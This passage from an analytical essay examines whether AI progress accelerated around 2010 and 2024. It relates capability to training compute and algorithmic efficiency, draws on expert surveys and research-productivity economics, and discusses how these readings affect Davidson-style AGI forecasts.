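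This increase does not directly measure the number of AI-written papers, because some authors probably used AI to finish work they understood well, and others may have responded to the new rules. But the number of theoretical computer scientists can hardly have doubled in a year, so most of the rise must come from more papers per person or from people outside the field.

These figures count submissions, and the number of accepted papers may grow much less. Counts from arXiv also include papers that no conference has accepted. STOC's call for papers requires authors to post every submission on arXiv before the deadline, which adds papers that the conference later rejects, including some that their authors would not otherwise have posted.

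The problem also affects studies that compare AI with other fields. Ahmed and Wahed's comparison group included FOCS, a theory conference much like STOC. Such conferences were a reasonable baseline for a change that mainly affected AI research in the 2010s, but they would be a poor one for the years since 2025, because AI tools are now raising the number of papers in the comparison fields as well.

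## What it means when inputs break and capabilities do not

Around 2010, growth in training compute rose from 0.17 to 0.65 orders of magnitude per year, nearly fourfold. Capability series show no matching change. Progress on individual benchmarks sped up at different dates or not at all, and most composite measures start too late to test for one. In 2024, by contrast, capability indices began to rise faster while training compute kept growing at the same rate.

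Neither mismatch is a contradiction, because how closely capabilities should follow compute depends on what else contributes to capabilities and on how tests turn ability into scores.

### A model linking inputs to capability

A simple model, close to the one in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, treats compute and algorithmic efficiency as interchangeable:

Capability = k × log₁₀(training compute × algorithmic efficiency) + constant

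Here k is the gain in capability from a tenfold increase in either factor. Capability grows each year by k times the sum of the two growth rates in OOM. If k stayed the same, it cancels out of the comparison between the periods:

Speed-up = (0.65 + efficiency growth after 2010) / (0.17 + efficiency growth before 2010)

Suppose efficiency grew by 0.23 OOM per year throughout, the rate Hernandez and Brown found for image recognition. Capability would then have grown 2.2 times as fast after 2010 as before (0.88 divided by 0.40). The table shows results under different assumptions about efficiency growth.

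| Efficiency growth before 2010, OOM per year | Efficiency growth after 2010, OOM per year | Speed-up in capability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3.8 times |
| 0.08 | 0.08 | 2.9 times |
| 0.23 | 0.23 | 2.2 times |
| 0.45 | 0.45 | 1.8 times |
| 0.78 | 0.78 | 1.5 times |
| 0.15 | 0.45 | 3.4 times |
| 0.32 | 0.23 | 1.8 times |

The faster efficiency was already improving, the less the extra compute changes the rate of capability growth. Epoch AI attributes about two-thirds of the improvement in language models over the decade to 2024 to larger scale. If that share held for AI in general, efficiency would add about half as much as compute, or 0.33 OOM per year. Capability growth would then have roughly doubled in 2010. A doubling is hard to establish in a short, noisy series. The acceleration detector described earlier tested for changes of that size and often reported them where none existed.

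However, the change in pace varied widely among the fields with enough data, rather than clustering around a doubling. On a log scale, errors in speech recognition fell at least ten times as fast after 2011 as in the decade before. Progress in image classification sped up about fivefold, though the baseline covers only one year, while the pace in chess and digit recognition barely changed. The model predicts a similar speed-up in every field because it uses one compute trend for all of AI. More compute would have greatly helped fields that switched to methods that could use it, but done little for those whose methods could not.

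### The 2024 acceleration in the same model

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* finds that the capability of leading models rose by 0.55 units a year, of which about 0.3 would have occurred with compute held fixed. The paper's estimate of k is 0.39 units per tenfold increase in compute, so compute growing fivefold a year (0.70 orders of magnitude) contributes about 0.27 units. Adding this to the 0.3 gives roughly the measured total.

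The paper's trend line breaks in April 2024, when growth rises from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. If compute contributed 0.27 units a year in both periods, the remaining growth rose about fivefold, from 0.08 to 0.42. To account for it, efficiency would have had to improve 1.6-fold a year before the break and 12-fold a year after it. Alternatively, k could have doubled, so that each tenfold increase in compute or efficiency brought twice as much capability as before.

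The acceleration in 2024 may also have come partly from an increase in the computing used to run models. Reasoning models use more computing to answer each question, and the usual data on training compute leave this out.

### How tests can hide or delay a break

A break can be hard to see in test scores even when the model is exactly right. The hypothetical example below assumes that efficiency grows by 0.23 orders of magnitude (OOM) per year, so that compute times efficiency grows by 0.40 OOM per year until 2010 and 0.88 afterwards. Scores follow an S-curve like the one used in the Epoch Capabilities Index. A system scores 50% on the easy test when its compute times efficiency is two OOM below the 2010 level, on the medium test when it is one OOM above, and on the hard test when it is five OOM above.

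| Test | 2002 | 2006 | 2010 | 2014 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 23% | 60% | 88% | 99.6% | 99.99% |
| Medium | 1% | 7% | 27% | 93% | 99.8% |
| Hard | 0.03% | 0.1% | 0.7% | 19% | 88% |

On the easy test, scores seem to stop improving after 2010, just when the underlying pace of progress more than doubled. On the hard test, scores barely change until the 2010s and rise most between 2014 and 2018, so an analyst would probably date the break several years late. Converting the scores to log odds would put the break back at 2010, but only if extreme scores, such as 0.03% (three correct answers in 10,000), were accurate.

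A slope break also takes time to detect in noisy data. Each year after 2010, compute rises a further 0.48 OOM above its old trend, but individual notable models typically lie a factor of about 65, or 1.8 OOM, above or below the trend line. If capability is equally scattered, the gap between the old and new trends takes almost four years to reach a single model's typical distance from the trend line. Averaging many models would reveal the change sooner, but few benchmarks from that period have many results a year.

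Diminishing returns could hide the break. The model already includes some, because each tenfold increase in compute adds the same amount of capability. If k had also halved around 2010, the speed-up would have been 1.1 instead of 2.2. Gains on individual benchmarks seem to get smaller over time. *Power-Law Trends in Speedrunning and Machine Learning* (2023) models improvements to benchmark records as shrinking along a power law, and concludes that sudden large improvements are fairly unlikely but possible.

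Returns are unlikely to have fallen just as compute growth rose unless the two were connected. Developers might have bought more compute because other ways of making progress had become harder.

### Output per unit of research effort

Economists have found many cases in which effort rises steeply and progress does not speed up. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, divide growth into two parts:

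Growth rate = research productivity × effective number of researchers

Bloom and colleagues' best-known example is Moore's law. Keeping up the doubling of chip density now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, so research productivity has fallen by the same factor. They report similar declines across the industries, products and firms they studied. A steady capability trend is therefore weak evidence that inputs were steady too.

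The size of any such decline depends on the scale used to measure progress. An essay published by the OECD gives a simplified example from farming, in which a constant research effort brings the same absolute increase in crop yields each year, so the growth rate falls from 1.5% to 1.0% as yields rise. Under Bloom and colleagues' approach, this would count as falling productivity, while critics reply that the same effort still brings the same gain. The problem is worse for AI because, unlike crop yields, AI capabilities have no natural unit.

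Tamay Besiroglu examined the question for machine learning in a 2020 thesis. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), by Ege Erdil, Besiroglu and Anson Ho, estimated the returns to software research. A return of 1 means efficiency eventually grows at the same rate as research effort, and a lower return means it grows more slowly. For computer chess, where the data are best, the estimate is 0.825. The 90% intervals elsewhere are wide, from 0.8 to 2.4 for computer vision and from 0.5 to 3.7 for reinforcement learning. These results don't show whether returns in AI as a whole are above or below 1.

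The paper also warns against dividing output growth by growth in research effort, a method that probably overstates the return for chess substantially. Davidson makes a rough calculation of this kind for image recognition. Efficiency rose 44-fold in seven years, or 5.5 doublings, while total researcher-years in AI doubled about once, assuming growth of 11% a year. This implies a return of 5.5, more than twice the top of the interval for computer vision. But effort on image recognition may have grown much faster than AI research in general, which would make the true return lower.

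Returns also affect how quickly a break in research effort would become visible. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses this equation:

Growth rate of efficiency = δ × (research spending)^λ × (efficiency)^(−φ)

Here δ is a constant, λ determines how much extra spending speeds up research, and φ determines how much harder further gains become as efficiency rises. The long-run return is λ/φ, which the model sets at 0.4/0.32, or 1.25.

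Suppose research spending grows by 5% a year until 2010 and by 20% a year afterwards. In this equation, efficiency growth eventually rises from about 6% to 25% a year, but it reaches only 11% after ten years and 16% after twenty because spending builds up over years rather than jumping in 2010. A sharp slope break in research spending would therefore look like a smooth acceleration in efficiency, and a test for a break at 2010 could easily miss it.

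### What researchers noticed

People who worked in AI during these years can say whether progress felt faster, without relying on a benchmark. In *AI Progress Estimate*, the economist Robin Hanson describes asking experts, starting in 2012, how far their subfield had moved towards human-level ability over the previous twenty years and whether progress had accelerated. Hanson wanted them to judge each subfield as it was defined twenty years earlier, so that they would not pick areas that had since done well. Many answered that their subfield had come 5% to 10% of the way.

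According to AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI*, nine of the roughly 15 participants gave a view on the pace of progress. Four saw acceleration, three saw no change and two saw a slowdown. The opening summary of AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey* (2014) mentions only one expert who observed acceleration, but the table below it lists all four.

The timing of the experts' answers matters more than the totals. None of the experts Hanson asked in 2012 had noticed acceleration. The four who had noticed it answered between 2014 and 2016, and three of them said when it began. One said in July 2015 that he had seen it only in the previous two or three years, and the other two said in 2016 that they had seen it in the previous five. By their accounts, it began between about 2011 and 2013, close to when speech and image recognition changed. But the sample is tiny, and Open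 Philanthropy notes that it consists of people Hanson happened to ask.

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) surveyed 352 researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences. 67% said that progress had been faster in the second half of their career, and only 10% said the first half. However, the median career was six years and the survey took place in mid-2016, so a typical respondent was comparing 2010–2013 with 2013–2016, both after the supposed break.

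Answers from researchers with longer careers are more informative. AI Impacts analysed 107 responses on progress within subfields, 38 of them from people with at least ten years' experience and eight from people with at least twenty. Most respondents in these groups also reported acceleration. Someone with twenty years' experience was comparing 1996–2006 with 2006–2016, so these eight answers are relevant to whether progress changed around 2010.

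The experienced researchers also described slower progress overall. AI Impacts asked how far subfields had come towards human-level ability and extrapolated from the answers. The median time remaining from 2020 was 24 years for researchers with less than ten years' experience and 142 years for those with at least twenty. Acceleration would produce such a gap, because longer careers include more of the earlier, slower years. Newcomers may also overrate the work they know best.

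Researchers may sincerely report acceleration even when the growth rate hasn't risen. If ability doubles every three years, a researcher with a six-year career sees twice as much absolute progress in the second half as in the first. A change in researchers' forecasts is no substitute for asking them about pace, either. In AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), researchers gave human-level AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2047, compared with 2060 a year earlier. Progress had evidently exceeded their expectations, but perhaps only because those expectations were too low.

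### Three readings of the change around 2010

One reading is that AI stayed in its old regime and received more input. Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, offer the best case for it, with a single equation for five decades of AI research:

Output = A × (computing capital)^0.2 × (researchers)^0.8

A stands for productivity. Douglas and Verstyuk took the exponents from US research and development firms, where pay accounts for about 80% of value added, rather than fitting them to the AI data. With a compute exponent of 0.2, output doubles once for every five doublings of compute. Leaving aside growth in the number of researchers, the compute trend before 2010 implies that output doubled about every nine years, and the later trend implies that it doubled every 2.3 years.

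These figures are close to what Douglas and Verstyuk measured. AI papers and patents doubled every ten years over the long run, while their index, built from thousands of machine learning benchmarks, doubled every 2.5 to 3 years. Since 2012, patents have grown as fast as the benchmark index. On this evidence, the pace can change a lot without a change in the relationship between inputs and results.

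The match has weak points. Papers did not speed up to the same extent, and chess programs improved about as fast as the benchmark index well before deep learning. The index has only 14 observations, and it rises when researchers add new tasks as well as when scores improve. Douglas and Verstyuk's measure of computing capital covers the whole US economy, so their argument requires AI's share of it to have grown. As evidence, they cite the ratio of NVIDIA's revenue to US investment in computer equipment, which rose from 1% in 2001 to 3% in 2010 and 18% in 2022. The ratio grew about 13% a year before 2010 and 16% a year afterwards, which is hardly a break. It is also only a rough guide to AI's share, because NVIDIA sold many of its chips for games.

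According to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson has expressed the compatible view that the current AI boom does not look different from earlier ones when judged from the outside.

The case for a new regime rests on fields that sped up by more than the extra compute can explain. Under the model, if only compute had changed, progress would have sped up by at most 3.8 times, far less than it did in speech recognition. On this reading, deep learning began a period in which algorithms improved faster. But no efficiency series goes back far enough to confirm this, and speech researchers may have increased their compute much faster than the rest of the field.

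A third possibility is that a change of method made existing inputs more useful. In the model, this is a rise in k. Deep networks kept improving with more computing power and data, so buying more of both became worthwhile. This would explain why spending on training began to grow faster even though hardware prices were falling no faster than before. It also fits the finding that progress sped up at different times on different benchmarks.

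The same explanation fits 2024. Reasoning models were a new method, and capability indices rose faster while training compute kept growing at the same rate. The gains also came mainly in programming and mathematics, which Epoch AI considers well suited to reinforcement learning. A general increase in inputs would more likely have raised performance across domains.

Of the three explanations, a change of method accounts for the most, but it is also the easiest to fit to almost any date, because analysts usually identify the important method after seeing which scores rose. In a fair test, they would first record when a field adopted a method and only then look at the field's results.

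### What would happen if spending slowed

The readings' predictions differ most when budgets are flat. If developers stopped increasing spending per training run, compute would grow only as fast as hardware price-performance, by about 0.13 OOM per year. The table shows an invented example in which compute now grows by 0.70 OOM per year and efficiency by 0.45.

| Reading | Efficiency growth after the slowdown | Pace of capability after the slowdown | Pace before 2010 |
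|---|---|---|---|
| New regime | Stays at 0.45 | 50% of today's | 28% of today's |
| Old regime, more input | Falls to 0.15 | 24% | 28% |
| Change of method that doubled k | Falls to 0.15 | 24% | 14% |

In a new regime, algorithms would keep improving quickly, and progress would slow by only half. If the old regime never ended, efficiency gains would fade along with the computing available for experiments, and progress would return to roughly its pre-2010 pace. Douglas and Verstyuk point out that AI's share of all computing cannot exceed 100%, so a rising share cannot compensate forever for slower progress in hardware.

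After a change of method, progress would slow just as much, but it would remain faster than before 2010 because each tenfold increase in compute would still bring more progress than it used to. Another new method could speed progress up again without more spending.

No slowdown has yet tested these predictions. Anthropic's recent models provide the closest test, because their capabilities kept rising while the compute used in their final training runs grew only modestly. But the company's total spending on compute grew much faster, so it is unclear whether its algorithms would have improved as fast on a flat research budget.

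### When to start counting

A forecaster's view of 2010 affects both which years count as evidence and how much each year counts. Extrapolating the answers to Hanson's survey in calendar time gives a median of 372 more years to human-level AI. At the growth rate from before 2010, compute would increase by 63 orders of magnitude in that time. At the later rate, the same increase would take 97 years. Neither trend could physically continue for that long, so the extrapolation is a poor forecast in either calendar time or compute, but it shows that the amount of progress in a year is not fixed.

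Davidson's semi-informative priors make this choice explicit by counting only the failed trials after a regime start-time. Choosing that date requires judging how relevant the earlier failures are, and faster growth in an input does not settle that question. Davidson's late start-time is 2000, roughly when a billion dollars could first buy hardware with computing power comparable to a human brain's.

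A trial can be a calendar year, a 1% increase in total researcher-years or a 1% increase in the largest amount of compute used to develop a system. The table gives Davidson's probabilities of AGI by 2036, as of the end of 2020.

| Trial | Central estimate | High chance of success on the first trial | Same, with counting from 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar year | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| Researcher-years | 8% | 15% | 25% |
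| Compute | 15% | 22% | 28% |

The first two rows count from 1956 except in the last column. The compute row already gives half its weight to a late start in the other columns, which is one reason moving the start to 2000 adds less to that row than to the researcher-years row.

When trials are based on compute, the framework already accounts for the faster growth after 2010, because each year after that contains more trials. A forecaster who believes that AI is still in its old regime with more input should therefore keep the 1956 start. Moving the start to 2010 because compute accelerated would count the same break twice. A later start needs a separate reason, such as the belief that failures with older methods reveal little about what deep learning can do. The new-regime and change-of-method readings both provide such a reason.

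When the input is researcher-years, the choice of growth rate matters more than a break in 2010, which the publication data hardly show. Estimates of growth in the number of AI researchers range from 3% to 21% a year in Davidson's sources. With a first-year chance of 1 in 300, the probability of AGI by 2036 rises from 3.2% to 11% across that range.

The effect of the compute break also depends on how valuable compute is compared with research. Davidson assumes that a doubling of total researcher-years is worth about five doublings of compute, based on the image-recognition calculation above. If the largest training run costs $100 billion by 2036, the first-year chance is again 1 in 300, and counting starts in 1956, this assumption gives a 13% probability of AGI by 2036. The probability rises to 22% if a doubling of research is worth one doubling of compute, and falls to 8.1% if it is worth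 ten.
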